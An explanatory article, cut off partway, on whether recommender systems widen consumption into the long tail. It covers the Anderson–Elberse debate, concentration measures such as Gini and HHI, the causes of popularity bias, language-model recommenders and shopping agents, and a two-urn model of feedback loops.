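# Long-tail consumption and recommender systems: do recommendations widen what people consume?

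## What is the long tail, and what counts as widening consumption?

A recommender system is software that picks which items from a large catalogue to show each user. Such systems choose the suggested products on Amazon, the personal playlists on Spotify and the videos on YouTube's home page. Shops and streaming services depend on them because their catalogues are now too large for anyone to browse in full. Audio streaming services carried 253 million tracks in 2025, according to the *Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, a company that compiles sales and streaming data.

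Most items in a large catalogue attract few consumers each, and together they make up the long tail. If you rank the items from most to least popular and plot how much people consume of each, the curve starts high, drops steeply, and then stays low and nearly flat for a long way, which is where the name comes from. The few most popular items are the head, or the superstars, and the moderately popular items between the head and the tail form the middle tail. The curve has no clear boundaries between these parts, so each study sets its own, and a finding about the tail means little unless the cut-off is given.

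Researchers and businesspeople have disagreed since the mid-2000s about whether recommender systems lead people into the tail or concentrate more consumption in the head. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people measuring different things.

### How a recommender system chooses

Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories viewed, bought or liked. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" is a familiar example. The method needs only a record of who consumed what, not a description of the items, so on its own it cannot recommend an item that nobody has tried.

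Content-based recommendation picks items with features similar to those of items the user liked. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) gives author, genre and mood as examples of such features. A new book already has an author and a genre, so a content-based system can recommend it as soon as it is published. However, the system's suggestions tend to stay close to what the user already knows.

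Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers. The data form a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, and nearly all of it is blank because each person has tried so little of the catalogue. To predict an entry, the system multiplies the user's list by the item's list, number by number, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the known entries, and the system then fills in the blanks with the same calculation. If a user's list is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (0.8, 0.3), the predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The system recommends the films with the highest scores.

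Recommender systems have the most data on popular items. This is one cause of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes warrant.

### From booksellers to the long tail

The argument began with books. A physical bookshop stocked between 40,000 and 100,000 of the roughly three million titles in existence. In *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu (Jeffrey) Hu and Michael D. Smith estimated how much the extra choice online added to consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. They put the gain for 2000 at between $731 million and $1.03 billion, at least five times what buyers gained from lower prices and stronger competition. *From Niches to Riches*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, estimated that books a physical shop would not normally stock made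 up 30 to 40 percent of Amazon's sales.

Those figures record what people bought once they could get obscure books, whether they found the books through a search, a review, a friend or a recommender system.

Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired* magazine, named the long tail in *The Long Tail*, an October 2004 article that became a book in 2006. He argued that hits dominated partly because shelf space was limited. A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD a year to pay for the half inch of shelf it occupied, and a cinema needed some 1,500 people over two weeks to justify showing a film. Shops therefore stocked what enough local people would buy, which made people's tastes look more uniform than they were. Online, where storage costs almost nothing, an obscure track earns the same margin per sale as a hit.

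Anderson used data from Rhapsody, a subscription music service with more than 735,000 tracks. Each of its top 400,000 tracks was streamed at least once a month, and the tracks below the top 10,000 had more streams in total than the top 10,000 did. Anderson also said that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles. That is hard to reconcile with the 30 to 40 percent above, which counts all titles below rank 100,000 and so should be larger. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from researchers' analysis of Amazon's sales patterns.

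Anderson argued that a catalogue made up only of obscure items fails because newcomers find nothing familiar to start from. His example was MP3.com, a site where any band could upload its songs. A successful service, in his account, draws people in with hits and then uses recommendations to guide them to more obscure items. On Rhapsody, a listener could go from Britney Spears to Pink, then No Doubt, then the Selecter, a ska band from Coventry, in three clicks. Anderson advised companies to "use recommendations to drive demand down the Long Tail". His 2006 book went further, predicting that the main effect of filters is to move people from the hits they know to the niches they do not. Fleder and Hosanagar, who quote this prediction, count recommender systems among these filters.

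The article's best-known story concerns *Touching the Void*, a 1988 mountaineering memoir that had nearly gone out of print. When Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a bestseller a decade later, Amazon's software suggested the older book to Krakauer's readers. They bought it and praised it, the extra sales produced more recommendations, and it eventually outsold *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. The story is weaker evidence than it seems that recommendations spread consumption. The publisher also rushed out a new edition, booksellers displayed the two books together, and a film followed. The book also spent fourteen weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, so it was no longer in the tail. The story shows how an obscure item can become a hit, but book sales as a whole could have been just as concentrated afterwards.

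### Elberse's reply

Anita Elberse, who taught marketing at Harvard Business School, answered with sales records, some from the same music service. In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), she analysed 32 million plays by more than 60,000 Rhapsody subscribers over three months of 2006. The top 10 percent of tracks took 78 percent of plays, and the top 1 percent took 32 percent. At Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post rental service with just under 16,000 titles, the top 10 percent took 48 percent of rentals, and the top 1 percent took 18 percent.

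She and her colleague Felix Oberholzer-Gee also tracked sales of nearly 5,500 home videos in the United States from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, which fits Anderson's account. But the number selling no copies in a given week quadrupled. Sales at the top also became more concentrated, as the number of titles making up the top 10 percent of weekly sales fell by more than half.

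At Quickflix, customers who rented at least one title from the least popular tenth of the catalogue took only 8 percent of their rentals from that tenth, and 34 percent from the most popular tenth. They averaged 50 rentals in six months, compared with 20 for customers who rented a popular title. Elberse concluded that obscure films had no separate audience, and that heavy viewers sometimes watched them but, on average, liked them less than the hits. She advised retailers not to steer customers towards the tail too often, and judged that hits "probably will remain dominant".

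Anderson replied that the result depends on where one draws the line between hits and tail, as Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits* (2008) reported. The Rhapsody figures support this. One percent of Rhapsody's million tracks is about 10,000, which Elberse compared to the whole music stock of a typical Wal-Mart. If the top 10,000 took 32 percent of plays, the other 68 percent went to the tracks below them, which agrees with Anderson's claim that Rhapsody streamed more music beyond its top 10,000 than within it. If the line is drawn at the top 100,000 instead, the tail's share drops to about 22 percent. The tail is therefore larger when hits are defined as a fixed number of items, such as a shop's stock, than when they are defined as a percentage of a huge catalogue.

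Anderson never predicted that hits would vanish. Knowledge at Wharton reported him saying that the head would "remain substantial". He and Elberse disagreed about the direction of change, and Elberse had the better data on that. But her data could not isolate the effect of recommendations, because catalogues grew, prices changed and people moved from shops to websites in the same years. Sales records alone also cannot show what people would have bought without recommendations.

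### Catalogues and concentration today

Catalogues are now far larger than any discussed in that exchange. Of the 253 million tracks that Luminate counted for 2025, 120.5 million had ten streams or fewer in the year, and about 55 million of those had none. About 88 percent of all tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer. Even if each of these tracks had reached the maximum for its band of stream counts, together they would have accounted for less than 1 percent of the year's 5.1 trillion streams.

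Most listening went to a group much larger than the superstars. About 541,000 tracks with between one million and 50 million streams each, 0.2 percent of the catalogue, accounted for 49.4 percent of all streams. The roughly 12,300 tracks above 50 million accounted for at least another 19 percent, based on the lower limits of Luminate's streaming bands. Together, these tracks make up less than 1 percent of the catalogue but more than two thirds of streaming, and they number over half as many as Rhapsody's entire catalogue in 2006. The old argument over whether to use percentages or fixed numbers therefore applies even more strongly here.

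Anyone can upload videos to YouTube, and most of them get little viewing. The analyst firm Omdia estimated that YouTube had 29 billion videos in December 2025 and that the least-watched 99 percent accounted for 9 percent of viewing time, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). In an earlier random sample, only 13 percent of videos had more than 1,000 views and 4.9 percent had none, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). Netflix chooses what it carries, and even its biggest hit accounts for a small share of viewing. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that members watched more than 97 billion hours in that period. No Film School's *97 Billion Hours* puts the most-viewed series, *His & Hers*, at 454.3 million hours, or about 0.5 percent of the total.

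These figures don't measure what recommender systems contributed. In music, growth in supply alone would be enough to lengthen the tail. The number of tracks grew by 37.9 million in 2025, and tracks with 100 streams or fewer made up 86 percent of that growth. In the same year, 1.9 million more tracks reached 1,000 streams than in 2024. The market could count as more or less concentrated, depending on the measure.

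### Two measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality between items, from 0, when people consume all items equally, to near 1, when a few items take almost everything. It comes from the Lorenz curve. Line the items up from least to most consumed, and let *L*(*u*) be the share of all consumption that goes to the least-consumed fraction *u* of them. With perfect equality the bottom half of items gets half the consumption, the bottom 90 percent gets 90 percent, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the market, the further the curve sags below it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal:

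*G* = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*u*) d*u*

Omdia's estimate for YouTube gives one point on such a curve, *L*(0.99) = 0.09. A Lorenz curve never rises above the line segment joining two of its points, so this point implies that YouTube's Gini coefficient is at least 0.90.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the HHI depends mostly on the largest items and changes little when the tail does. An item with 30 percent of the market adds 0.09 to the index, while a thousand items that split 10 percent equally add 0.00001 between them. The inverse of the HHI is the number of equal-sized items that would produce the same index, so an HHI of 0.25 corresponds to four items and an HHI of 0.5 to two.

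Suppose four users consume one item each: the first A, the second B, the third C and the fourth D. After a recommender system is introduced, all four consume A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but the number of different items consumed across the group falls from four to two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different items per user | 1 | 2 |
| Users consuming A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
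| Market shares | 25% each | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 |
| HHI | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient over the four items | 0 | 0.5 |

Nobody now consumes C and D, the bottom half of the items, so the curve stays at zero until *u* = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is 0.25, so the second Gini value is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Each user consumes twice as many different items as before, but C and D have each lost their only consumer.

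The choice of which items to count can change the result. Suppose an analyst counts only items that somebody consumed, as easily happens with sales records. C and D then drop out of the second column, A and B are equal, and the Gini coefficient is 0 both before and after. Or suppose that nobody's behaviour changes but the shop adds four items that nobody buys. The Gini coefficient over the catalogue rises from 0 to 0.5, while the HHI stays at 0.25. In the same way, the tens of millions of nearly unplayed tracks added each year raise music's Gini coefficient. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore hold the catalogue fixed when they study how a recommender system affects sales.

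Both measures also ignore which items are which. If *Touching the Void* and a former bestseller trade places, neither number moves.

### Distinctions on which the findings turn

The four-user case separates two things that people confuse when they say recommendations "broaden" taste. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over items. Individual diversity can rise while aggregate diversity falls. Fleder and Hosanagar explain that this should be common because a system can push each person to products that are new to them while pushing similar people towards the same ones. A customer who reports discovering new things through recommendations may therefore be right even if the market is narrowing. Serendipity, which in most of this research means a recommendation that is relevant, new to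 the user and unexpected, also concerns individuals rather than the market, since a worldwide hit can be new to somebody.

An item's market share can also fall while its absolute sales stay the same. If every user in the example keeps their original item and all of them also consume A, C still has its one consumer, but total consumption rises from four to seven, so C's share falls from 25 to 14 percent and the HHI rises to 0.39. A musician in C's position earns the same as before if she is paid a fixed amount per play, but less if a fixed pot is divided by share of plays. Exposure, which means being shown to users whether or not they then consume the item, differs from both share and sales, because a system can show tail items far more often without anyone choosing them.

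A third distinction is between items and genres. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) found that R&B and hip-hop's share of consumption on the Billboard 200, the weekly chart of the most popular albums in the United States, fell from 41 percent in the first half of 2023 to 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Pop, country, rock and Latin music were among the genres that gained share. Consumption on the chart became more diverse by genre, but the shift took place entirely within the head, because every album on the chart is by definition a hit. A rock listener can also reach the tail without leaving the genre, by moving from famous bands to unknown ones.

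Whether a recommender system widens consumption also depends on what it is compared with. Fleder and Hosanagar define a system's bias by comparing the Gini coefficient of sales with the system to the coefficient without it, all else equal. But shops without a recommender system often had a bestseller list, which steers people towards hits more strongly than most algorithms do. Suppose sales would have a Gini coefficient of 0.70 with no guidance, 0.80 with a bestseller list and 0.75 with a recommender system. The system then widens consumption if it replaces the list but narrows it if there was no guidance before. Companies that already run a recommender system usually test a new algorithm against the old one, which shows which of the two spreads consumption further but not whether either spreads it further than no guidance would.

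## Why do recommendation algorithms favour popular items?

Recommender systems favour popular items because of how they calculate recommendations, without anyone having to program in that preference. This happens even with a method as simple as item-to-item collaborative filtering, which counts the buyers that two items share.

### How a rare item loses

Suppose a bookshop has 10,000 customers, 400 of whom bought a certain gardening book. The shop's recommender system has to pick one title to show next to that book. It can pick a bestseller with 2,000 buyers or a book about ferns with four buyers, two of whom also bought the gardening book.

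| | Bestseller | Fern book |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 2,000 | 4 |
| Buyers who also own the gardening book | 120 | 2 |
| Number that chance alone would give (4% of buyers) | 80 | 0.16 |
| Actual number ÷ chance number | 1.5 | 12.5 |

If the system ranks books by the number of shared buyers, the bestseller comes first, with 120 to the fern book's 2. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which divides the number of shared buyers by the square root of the product of the two books' buyer counts. This narrows the gap, but the bestseller still scores higher, at 0.13 to 0.05. The fern book ranks first only if the system compares the number of shared buyers with the number expected by chance.

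That comparison is unreliable because the 12.5 depends on two people. If one of them had not bought the gardening book, the ratio would be 6.25, whereas losing one shared buyer would move the bestseller's ratio only from 1.50 to 1.49. The shop also has many other rare books. If four random customers buy a title, there is about a 0.9 percent chance that at least two of them own the gardening book. Among 10,000 such titles, about 90 would look as closely related to gardening as the fern book does by coincidence, and a list ranked by this ratio would be full of them.

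Engineers therefore make their systems discount small counts. One simple correction adds 10 to both the actual number and the chance number, which pulls the ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence. The bestseller's ratio becomes 130 ÷ 90 = 1.44 and the fern book's becomes 12 ÷ 10.16 = 1.18, so the bestseller ranks first again. The fern book may be the better match, but the system has too little data to distinguish it from the coincidences. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with "frequently bought together" suggestions, where the rules with the most support usually involve very popular items and rules for niche items are hard to establish.

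Even with enough data to remove the noise, a recommender might still favour popular items. Suppose 30 percent of a gardening book's buyers own a bestseller and 0.5 percent own a book about ferns. A system with accurate estimates of these rates would still recommend the bestseller if it were designed to pick a book the customer is likely to buy. Offline evaluation, which scores an algorithm on recorded past behaviour, can reward the same choice. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that averaging accuracy over all users favours algorithms that satisfy the majority.

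Algorithms that learn from the data by repeated adjustment also tend to favour popular items. In matrix factorisation, the algorithm adjusts the numbers that represent a film each time it processes one of that film's ratings, so it adjusts them far more often for a film with thousands of ratings than for one with a handful. The numbers for popular items therefore settle fastest and have a disproportionate influence on the finished model, according to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025). Some newer recommender systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues that frequent items gain a small lead in score early in training, and that a later step makes this lead much larger by exponentiating the scores to turn them into weights. An item that leads by 1 in score gets about 2.7 times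 the weight, and an item that leads by 3 gets about 20 times. The mathematical argument uses a simplified training goal, so it explains how the effect could arise but doesn't show how large it is in a working service.

### Tastes, exposure and amplification

The records that algorithms learn from are already skewed before any algorithm uses them, because some items please more people, cost less or are advertised more. Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, gives the example of Shakira, whose fame did not come from streaming recommendations.

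Past exposure skews the records too. People can consume only what they come across, so *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) calls the log of their behaviour "a censored view of user preference". If users tend to click whatever comes first in a list, a model trained on their clicks learns to rate the items in first place more highly. A song may have a million plays because many people love it, or because an earlier system recommended it widely.

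The algorithm can then amplify any skew in the data. This is the easiest part to measure, because it only requires comparing an item's popularity in the data with how often the system recommends it. Abdollahpouri found that collaborative filtering recommended some films to about 70 percent of users when about 40 percent had rated them. Separating taste from the effect of past exposure is harder and generally requires an experiment that varies what people see. The two also become harder to separate over time, because recommendations influence the data that the algorithm learns from next.

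### Measuring the bias

Any measure of popularity bias needs some estimate of users' tastes. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, use what each person has already consumed. If φ(*a*) is the number of ratings that film *a* has received, *R* the set of films the system recommends to a user and *H* the set of films in the user's history, their log popularity difference is

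Δ = (1/|*R*|) Σ log φ(*a*) over *R* − (1/|*H*|) Σ log φ(*a*) over *H*

A value of zero means the recommendations are as popular as the films the user normally watches. A value of 0.69 means the recommendations typically have twice as many ratings as those films. The logarithms keep a few blockbusters from dominating the average.

An average can hide a poor match, though. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, therefore proposed user popularity deviation, which is the distance between the shares of head, middle-tail and tail items in a user's history and the shares in their recommendations. If a user's history is 30 percent head, 20 percent middle tail and 50 percent tail, recommendations with the same mix have a deviation of zero. The paper illustrates why this matters with two imaginary algorithms that recommend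 the same items equally often overall. One recommends hits to people who like them, and the other recommends them to people who don't. The Gini coefficient and the average popularity of the recommendations are the same for both algorithms.

Both measures use a person's history to represent their taste, but that history also depends on what the person was shown. A score of zero may therefore mean only that a system is repeating an older system's bias.

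### What the older studies found

The best-known figures come from studies published between 2020 and 2022, which ran standard algorithms on public datasets. In MovieLens 1M, a set of one million film ratings, Abdollahpouri defined the head as the most popular films that together received about 20 percent of ratings. This group contained 111 films, less than 3 percent of the catalogue. All the recommendations from item-based collaborative filtering were for these films, as were 99 percent of those from user-based collaborative filtering, which looks for similar people instead of similar items. For two forms of matrix factorisation, the shares were 74 and 64 percent, still more than three times the head's share of ratings. Films by three directors made up half of all recommendations from the item-based method.

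These numbers come from particular versions of the algorithms on one dataset. Abdollahpouri found less amplification on listening data from the music site Last.fm, where the most popular item had reached fewer than 14 percent of users, compared with about 45 percent for the most popular film on MovieLens.

People with niche tastes fared worst. Abdollahpouri and colleagues split MovieLens users into three equal groups by the share of head films in their history. The item-based method recommended only head films, even to the group least interested in them. Kowald and Lacic (2022), in *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, similarly split users in music, film, book and anime datasets into three groups of 1,000. They tested how well four collaborative filtering algorithms predicted ratings. Errors were largest for the users least interested in popular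 items in all 16 combinations of dataset and algorithm.

Predicted ratings were consistently less accurate for the niche group, but the gap was not always large. With a standard user-based method, the average error on MovieLens's five-point scale was 0.80 for the niche group and 0.72 for the group that liked popular films most. For books, rated out of ten, the corresponding errors were 1.40 and 1.21.

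In Kowald and Lacic's data, people with less interest in popular items also tended to have consumed more, like the Quickflix customers in Elberse's study who rented obscure films. A heavy viewer eventually runs out of blockbusters, so a history full of obscure films doesn't necessarily mean that the person dislikes hits. Even so, another list of hits is unlikely to be much use to them.

### When is popularity bias a harm?

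Popular items are often good recommendations. Many people like them, sometimes because they are better. They are a sensible first guess for a new user the system knows nothing about. A few familiar titles can also reassure people that the rest of the list is worth trying, whereas a list of only obscure items may put them off.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on popularity bias and found that most treated a focus on popular items as a problem in itself. Few explained who it would harm in the application they studied, and very few included tests with real users. The survey proposes that a system has popularity bias when its focus on popular items is strong enough to limit the system's value or harm some of the people involved.

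Whether a system counts as biased depends on the definition. Some researchers count any tilt towards popular items, even when a bestseller suits the user. Lichtenberg and colleagues count recommendations as biased only when they are more popular than the items in the user's own history, so a system can recommend blockbusters to a blockbuster fan without bias. Under the impact-based definition, the same recommendations could still be biased if they include only films the fan was going to watch anyway.

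The bestseller is the safer prediction in the bookshop, but the fern book may be the more useful recommendation. Suppose that showing the bestseller raises a customer's chance of buying it from 30 to 31 percent, while showing the fern book raises the chance of a sale from 0.5 to 3 percent. Recommending the fern book then adds 2.5 sales per hundred customers, compared with one for the bestseller. An offline test would still favour the bestseller, because purchase records don't show which purchases would have happened without the recommendation. With different numbers, the bestseller could be the better choice for the shop as well.

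The effect on creators is more contested. A musician the system never recommends has less chance to build an audience, and the loss may fall on groups that already had fewer opportunities. But some items are unpopular because few people would enjoy them. Klimashevskaia and colleagues argue that promoting arbitrary unpopular items is not in itself fair, and that anyone who calls the bias unfair should say which principle it violates. They also describe a different harm on social media, where false or inflammatory posts can attract a lot of attention and popularity-based systems then spread them further.

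The impact-based definition addresses the right question, but applying it requires evidence of what people would have done otherwise and whether they were better off, which recommendation lists alone can't provide. Measures such as the log popularity difference are easier to calculate, and are best treated as signs of possible harm. The case for harm is strongest for users with niche tastes, whose recommendations fail to reflect much of what they have chosen before.

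### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend items without any purchase records. A user describes what they want, and the model names products or films that appeared in its training text. Famous items appear in that text far more often than obscure ones, so one might expect the model to favour them strongly.

Lichtenberg and colleagues tested this with models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a MovieLens user's viewing history and asked it to recommend ten films. They checked how often the ten included a film they had held back from the user's history.

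| Method | Log popularity difference | Users with a held-back film in their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had less popularity bias than either form of collaborative filtering, but they were also far less accurate, partly because they saw only one user's history and had no list of the films in the dataset. Their low bias scores are weak evidence of good recommendations, because a list that suited nobody, with about three-quarters top hits and one-quarter random films, would also score close to zero on this measure.

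Later work has not settled whether language models reduce popularity bias. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often popular and less popular items appeared among language models' right and wrong predictions, and concluded that the bias remained. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used without further training often have a weaker popularity bias than traditional systems, but that they can also amplify it. If a company trains a model further on its own logs, the model can also absorb any skew towards popular items in those logs.

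In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. They switched off web search and made each request 40 times per model, which produced 1,200 lists.

The recommendations did not closely follow popularity, which the researchers measured using a brand-tracking firm's scores for salience, roughly how readily a brand comes to mind. Among cruise lines, Carnival and Royal Caribbean had the highest salience and ranked near the top of the recommendations. But Viking also did well despite a much lower score, and the models almost never recommended Disney, which scored higher than Viking. Large brands such as Craftsman (drills), Braun (coffee makers) and L.L.Bean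 (jackets) never appeared. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend premium brands.

Yet the lists were very concentrated. All 240 lists for cordless drills contained the same five brands, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. The models did not simply pick the best-known brands, so popularity bias was low even though concentration was high.

Google search interest was the strongest of five possible predictors of a brand's prominence, followed by the amount of online conversation about the brand. Advertising, news coverage and Wikipedia views added little once the researchers considered all five together. Search interest is itself a kind of popularity, so the finding of "limited" bias depends partly on the choice of measure. The study also provides little evidence about the long tail, because the researchers compared mainly the major brands in each category.

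More detailed requests brought in some of the missing brands. When the prompts described a shopper's needs and budget, Craftsman appeared in 35 percent of drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5 percent of jacket lists. When the prompts borrowed wording from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 89 percent. The models had evidently learned about both brands but seldom named them in response to ordinary requests. Detailed prompts would be less likely to bring up a small company whose name hardly appears in the training text.

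Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, suggests that training has two opposing effects on which brands a language model recommends. Frequent mentions in the training text should favour large brands, while later training to be helpful and even-handed should encourage the model to name several options. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, put 250 questions about five industries, each represented by ten brands, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro in February 2026 and again in September. In February, the Gini coefficient of how often the systems named each brand averaged 0.30, which is fairly even, and the order of the brands by share of recommendations was almost the same in September. The study did not measure either effect directly. The Gini coefficient also covers only brands that the researchers selected, mostly revenue leaders, and 55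 of the questions named at least one of them. The coefficient would be much higher if it included every small firm that the systems never named.

Both of these studies sent their questions through developer interfaces, but shoppers mostly use the chatbots, which can give different answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the chatbot and developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and to the AI Overviews in Google Search, three times each. For the same question, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12 percent of their displayed web domains in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 15 percent.

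The chatbots' product suggestions also changed from one attempt to the next. Of the products that appeared in either of two answers, an average of 18% appeared in both for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. This variation could spread sales, since two people who ask the same question may see different products. But a chatbot that rotated among a dozen famous phones would also produce low overlap, so the result doesn't show that the suggestions reach the tail.

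### Shopping agents

An AI shopping agent goes further and makes the choice for the customer. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, can fill a cart and make routine purchases, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). An agent that picks from a shop's listings doesn't have to recall product names from its training, so obscure items are at least among its options.

Name recognition can decide which product a language model chooses. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three language models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the products had identical prices, ratings, review counts and descriptions, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. If the name made no difference, the real brand would have been chosen in about a tenth of the trials.

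A small difference in quality was enough to overturn this. In head-to-head comparisons, the invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, its price 7.3 percent lower or its review count 1.6 times as large. Across a larger set of trials, the brand name explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent. But with the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and only 22 percent with Claude Sonnet.

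The 1.2 percent figure probably understates the advantage of being popular. Chu and Hou varied the review counts independently of the brand, but in a real shop a product that sells well also collects more reviews. A newcomer is unlikely to have 1.6 times as many reviews as the market leader. An agent that ignores brand names can still favour popular products by giving weight to review counts.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop, filled each page with eight real Amazon listings from one product category, and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions on the page. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person. Doubling a product's review count would let the seller raise its price by 19 percent with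 Claude, 37 percent with GPT-4.1 and 17 percent with Gemini without losing sales.

An "Overall Pick" badge had a larger effect, raising a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini. If a shop gives such badges to products that already sell well, agents will increase those products' lead.

The agents' choices were concentrated in some categories. Claude bought one Fitbit model 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the other two agents and the 12.5 percent that an even split among eight products would give. Among staplers, no agent ever chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow products. The researchers did not run the same test with people, so the results don't show whether agents concentrate sales more than human shoppers do. One reason to expect that they do is that human shoppers' different tastes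 help spread their purchases, while customers who give the same agent the same vague request all get the same model's preferences.

Those preferences can also change when the model is updated. When the researchers switched from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, market shares shifted substantially, even though the products on sale were the same. The agent also went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top.

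## Does the loop between recommendations and consumption make hits bigger?

A recommender system learns from what people consumed, including what they consumed because of its earlier recommendations. This creates a feedback loop in which a product that sells more than others for any reason gets recommended more, which raises its sales and leads to still more recommendations. *Touching the Void* became a bestseller partly in this way. It is harder to tell whether the loop makes hits bigger across a whole catalogue, because nobody can rerun a shop's history without it. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on mathematical models and simulations, and on one well-known experiment that ran the same market eight times.

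### The two-urn model

Fleder and Hosanagar modelled the loop with two products, white (*w*) and black (*b*). Buyers arrive one at a time and each buy one product. Without a recommendation, a buyer would choose *w* with probability *p*. The system recommends whichever product has sold more, and the buyer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. The model is named after two urns of balls. The first holds white and black balls in the proportions *p* and 1 − *p*, and a draw from it gives the buyer's own preference. The second starts with one ball of each colour and gains a ball of the colour sold with every sale. Its majority colour determines the recommendation.

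Suppose *w* leads. A buyer accepts the recommendation with probability *r* and buys *w*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *r*, the buyer follows their own preference, which is *w* with probability *p*. If *b* leads, only buyers who ignore the recommendation can end up with *w*. The chance that the next sale is *w* is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*) + *r* when *w* leads, and *p*(1 − *r*) when *b* leads.

If one product keeps its lead for good, *w*'s share of all sales settles at the corresponding value. The two values differ by *r*, so the more readily people accept recommendations, the more *w*'s final share depends on which product leads. Product *w* can keep its lead only if the first value is above one half, and *b* only if the second is below one half.

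When *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.25, *w* still gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5 percent of sales if *b* gets ahead by luck, so *w* soon overtakes it. Only *w* can keep a lead, and it ends up with 67.5 + 25 = 92.5 percent of sales instead of 90, so the loop makes the hit slightly bigger.

With *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.75, either *w* or *b* can keep a lead. If *w* gets ahead, its share of the market settles at 89 percent. If *b* gets ahead, its share settles at 86 percent, although it would have been 45 percent without recommendations.

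The less liked product, *b*, wins almost half the time. When sales are level, the next sale is *w* with probability 0.5125. Once *w* is one sale ahead, there is an 87 percent chance that *b* never draws level again. The corresponding figures for *b* are 0.4875 and 84 percent. Multiplying each pair gives the probability that the next sale starts a permanent lead, which is 0.448 for *w* and 0.410 for *b*. Otherwise, sales become level again and the process starts over. The probability that *b* wins is therefore 0.410 ÷ (0.410 + 0.448), or about 48 percent.

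| *p* | *r* | Share of *w* if *w* leads | Share of *w* if *b* leads | Chance that *b* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 93% | lead cannot last | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 85% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 70% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 89% | 14% | 48% |

The third row shows how the loop can reduce concentration. Without recommendations, the market splits 60 to 40. With recommendations, it splits 45 to 55 if *b* takes the lead, which is more even. This can happen only when the preference is mild and the recommender is weak, and even then it is the less likely outcome. Averaged over both outcomes, the Gini coefficient still rises, from 0.10 to 0.17.

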